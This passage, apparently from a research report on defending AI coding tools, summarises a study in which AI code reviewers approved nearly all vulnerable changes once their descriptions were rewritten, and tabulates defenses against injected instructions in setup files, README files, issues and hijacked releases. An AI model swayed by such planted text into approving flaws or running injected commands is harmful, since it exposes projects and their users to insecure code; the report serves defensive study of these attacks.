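The AI review tools that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested approved almost all vulnerable changes after their descriptions were repeatedly rewritten, but regained their earlier accuracy once the researchers removed the text around the code. A project could therefore have one AI reviewer see only the code and another also see the author's explanation, and ask a person to look when they disagree. The code-only reviewer would sometimes reject good changes for lack of context, and the experiment didn't measure how often.

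### Results by entry point

The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones for false text and hijacked releases. A dash means that none of these tests covered that combination. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Model memory | Setup files | Rules files, skills and web pages | Issues and pull requests | Existing code | Hijacked releases |
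|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | — | Up to 93% for a hidden source; vulnerable versions only when named | — | Insecure logging fell from 54.2% to 43.3% in one model | Gap between good and bad examples fell from 25–49 points to 11–32 | — |
| Later AI review | — | 10 of 10, after the install | — | 29 of 33 rejected; 1 of 33 after rewritten descriptions | Flaw identified in 69.9% of cases when asked | — |
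| Human review | — | Injected commands identified in 0 of 45 README reviews | — | — | — | — |
| Retrieved documentation | Fewer invented names in 18 of 32 combinations | — | — | — | — | — |
| Pre-install check | — | 10 of 11 scenarios | — | — | — | — |
| YUL | 93% and 96% of outdated versions corrected | — | — | — | — | — |
| Cooldown of one day | — | — | — | — | — | 5 of 5, calculated from dates |
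| Isolation and limited credentials | — | — | — | — | — | — |
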